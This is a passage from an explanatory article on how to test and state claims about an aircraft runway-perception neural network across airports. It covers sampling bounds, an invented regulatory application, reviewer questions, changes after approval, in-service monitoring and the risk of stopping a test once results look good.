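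150/300 × 149/299 × 148/298 × 147/297 = 6.1%.

With five failing airports, it is 3.0%. At 95% confidence, the developer can rule out five failing airports but not four, so up to four of the other 150 may still fail. The table gives this bound for other numbers of tests.

| Airports tested, all passing | Airports not tested | Untested airports that may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 270 | 27 |
| 60 | 240 | 13 |
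| 150 | 150 | 4 |
| 225 | 75 | 2 |
| 270 | 30 | 1 |
| 285 | 15 | 0 |

To claim with 95% confidence that no untested airport fails, the developer has to test 285 of the 300, because a single failing airport would then have a 5% chance of being among the 15 left out. It is simpler to test those 15 as well.

If one of the 150 tested airports fails, up to six of the others may fail too. Like the earlier bounds, these figures assume that the verdicts are correct and that the airports were drawn at random.

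If 50 of the 300 airports supplied training data, the developer should draw the test airports from the other 250 and apply the bound only to those 250.

### Any airport that meets the conditions

The broadest claim is that the system works at any airport meeting certain conditions. No sample can support this claim taken literally, since a failure at one untested airport would make it false. A test can support a claim about the share of airports where the system fails, among those that met the conditions when the developer drew the sample. Extending that claim to airports that open or qualify later requires assuming that they resemble the existing ones.

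The conditions must be ones a pilot or operator can check. "Clear markings" is open to argument, whereas a minimum runway width isn't.

The conditions in the claim must stay fixed once testing begins. Suppose a network passes at 58 of 59 airports and fails at one with a road running alongside the runway. The developer could add "no parallel road" to the conditions and report 58 passes out of 58. Almost any failing airport has some unusual feature, so a developer could exclude nearly every failure this way. The new condition may be a sensible safety measure, but the developer has to test the revised claim on newly drawn airports.

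### A model claim

The following statement is about an invented network.

> The target population is the 1,150 European airports on the developer's list of 1 March 2026 that have a paved, marked runway and supplied no development data. The developer drew 100 of them at random and simulated 40 randomly chosen approaches to each. An approach fails if, for more than two seconds, the network gives no position or gives one that is wrong by more than 10 metres. An airport is failing if more than 10% of approaches to it fail. Approaches failed at only one of the 100 airports. With 95% confidence, at most 4.8% of the 1,150 airports are failing. The developer set the sample size and criteria before testing, tested one network once, and excluded no airport after the draw. The claim does not cover night, snow, visibility below 5 km, or images from a real camera.

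The 4.8% is the Clopper–Pearson bound for one failure in 100, raised slightly because a failing airport could pass 40 approaches by chance. Up to about 55 airports could fail under this bound, and the statement does not identify them. A reader can disagree with the 10-metre limit or ask for real images, but can see exactly what the developer is claiming.

A more familiar claim is: "We validated the network on 400,000 images, and it located the runway correctly in 97% of them." This could be true even if all the images came from one airport, or if the network had trained on most of the images, so an airline can't use it to predict how the network will perform at a new airport.

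### An invented application

Suppose a developer submits that second statement to a national authority and asks to use the network at all 500 of the country's airports that meet its conditions. The reviewer requests the underlying records.

The 400,000 images show 40 airports, with 10,000 frames each. The developer trained on 300,000 images from 30 of the airports. The 97% comes from the other 100,000, which cover ten airports with 20 approaches of 500 frames each. The headline number of images is therefore four times the number tested, even before considering how similar the frames are.

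The reviewer next checks how the developer chose the airports. The developer drew all 40 at random from the 500, then drew the ten test airports at random from the 40, and kept the random seeds. This part of the application is sound and allows an inference about the 470 airports that supplied no training data.

The application gives a margin of error of 0.1 percentage points for the 97%. The reviewer asks for separate results and learns that the network failed on 1% of frames at nine airports and on 21% at the tenth. The average failure rate is 3%, with a standard error of 2 points calculated from the ten airports. With so few airports, the 95% margin is about 4.5 points, more than 40 times the stated margin. That margin also relies on a normal approximation that fits these ten rates badly.

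At the tenth airport, 5 of 20 approaches failed, which is above the developer's 10% threshold. No approaches failed at the other nine. One failing airport out of ten gives an upper bound on π of 39%, so more than 180 of the 470 airports could be failing. There is also up to a 12% chance that a failing airport shows no failures in 20 approaches, and allowing for this raises the bound to 45%.

Finally, according to the development log, the team tried three versions of the network at the ten test airports and submitted the best. One way to correct for this is to divide the tolerated 5% chance of error equally among the three versions. The bound then rises to 54%, so the test results don't rule out that the network fails at half of the country's unseen airports.

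The reviewer could still consider a short list of approved airports. The nine that passed are candidates, but 20 approaches to one airport without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 14% there.

### What further airports would buy

The developer offers to test the same network at more airports. The table shows the upper bound on π from a new random draw, without the original ten airports and assuming correct verdicts.

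| New airports | None fails | One fails | One in ten fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% | 24% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 19% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 16% |

The last column is a warning that, if the network really does fail at about one airport in ten, testing it at 100 more would mainly confirm that failure rate. At that rate, the network has about a 0.2% chance of passing at every one of 60 new airports.

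The developer would do better to find out why the tenth airport failed, add all ten test airports to the training set, and train a new network. They would then need to test the new network at some of the other 460 airports. With 20 approaches to each airport and no failures, a 5% bound requires 67 airports rather than 59, to allow for errors in the verdicts.

### A reviewer's questions

EASA suggests that authorities ask how developers selected their data, whether the data are representative, and how they verified generalization. For runway perception, a reviewer can ask narrower questions that are harder to answer vaguely.

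| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which airports does the claim cover, and where is the list? | The developer describes suitable airports but has no list, so the population can change after a failure. |
| How and when did you choose the test airports? | There is no record of a random draw, or its date is later than the first results. |
| Which airports did you drop after the draw? | Airports with poor images or refused permission have disappeared from the total. |
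| Did any data from the test airports enter development? | The team split the data by frame or runway, or can't name its pretraining data. |
| How many versions did you test at these airports? | The submitted network is the best of several. |
| What was the result at each airport? | Only a pooled score is available. |
| How many separate approaches did you make to each? | Thousands of frames come from one or two descents. |
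| How did you count rejected outputs? | The failure rate leaves out approaches on which the system gave no guidance. |
| Is this the network that will fly? | The team retrained it after the test. |
| When did you decide how many airports to test? | Testing stopped just after the bound reached its target. |

If airports were dropped from the sample, the reviewer can count each one as a failure and recalculate the bound. Suppose the developer drew 62 airports but reported results for only 59, all of which passed. Counting the missing three as failures raises the bound from 5% to about 12%. The developer may have good evidence that leaving them out was harmless, and the higher bound is a reason to provide it.

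### Adding airports after approval

An operator with a list of approved airports will eventually want to add to it. If the network stays the same, the developer can test each new airport separately and keep the existing results. New airports should meet the same standard as the original ones, or the list will gradually fill with airports that had an easier test.

If the developer retrains the network on images from the new airport, the existing results at all the others apply only to the old version. Retraining usually improves performance at the new airport but could worsen it elsewhere, so the developer should repeat the tests at every airport on the list. A general claim about unseen airports also needs new evidence if the old test results guided the retraining. EASA notes that another round of training or data collection after a poor test may invalidate the test set and require a new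 one.

EASA does not currently accept systems that continue learning in operation, so a network cannot adapt to each airport where it is used. The agency also expects to need guidance on when a change to an approved AI system is major or minor. Changing a few parameters might seem minor, but the effect at 300 airports is hard to predict without testing.

### Monitoring in service

In the landing example, EASA proposes comparing the system's outputs with satellite positioning and, where available, the instrument landing system. When storage is limited, the aircraft could record only when there is a disagreement or high uncertainty. Those recordings help find faults, but to calculate a failure rate, the operator also has to log the number of approaches at each airport, including the uneventful ones.

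Recording only uncertain cases would be particularly risky at unfamiliar airports, because the Daedalean network was often confident and wrong on excluded runways. Comparing its output with another sensor's would catch some of these errors.

Service records detect changes best at busy airports. Suppose an operator checks approaches in groups of 20 and raises an alarm when two or more in a group fail. With a failure rate of 1%, 1.7% of groups would trigger the alarm by chance. If new paint raises the rate to 10%, each group has a 61% chance of triggering it. At an airport with 20 landings a day, the alarm would probably go off within a few days, but an airport with two landings a week would need ten weeks to complete one group.

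Service records are much weaker evidence about new airports. Airlines choose destinations for commercial reasons, and pilots may stop using the system where it has performed badly. A million landings at 40 airports would show how well the network works at those 40, but those airports would not be a random sample of all airports.

### Stopping when the results look good

A developer who tests airports one at a time will be tempted to stop as soon as the bound reaches its target. For a 5% bound, that is at 59 airports with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three, 181 with four or 208 with five. Each result would support the claim if the developer had fixed that number of airports beforehand.

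The problem is that the developer gets six chances to pass. With only the first two, at 59 and 93 airports, a network with a true π of 5% passes 7.5% of the time, as in the earlier example. With all six, it passes 12.6% of the time, so the developer would report 95% confidence each time when the procedure gives only about 87%. Stopping because the money runs out is harmless, provided the decision doesn't depend on the results.

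Developers can look at the results early if they plan for it. For example, they could test 72 airports, then stop and claim the 5% bound if none fails. If exactly one fails, they test another 26 and make the claim only if all of those pass. With π at 5%, the chance of passing is 2.5% at each stage, or 5.0% in total, so the plan keeps the stated confidence. If it ends at the first stage, it needs 13 more airports than the usual test that allows no failures. If it goes to the second, it needs five more than the usual test that allows one.
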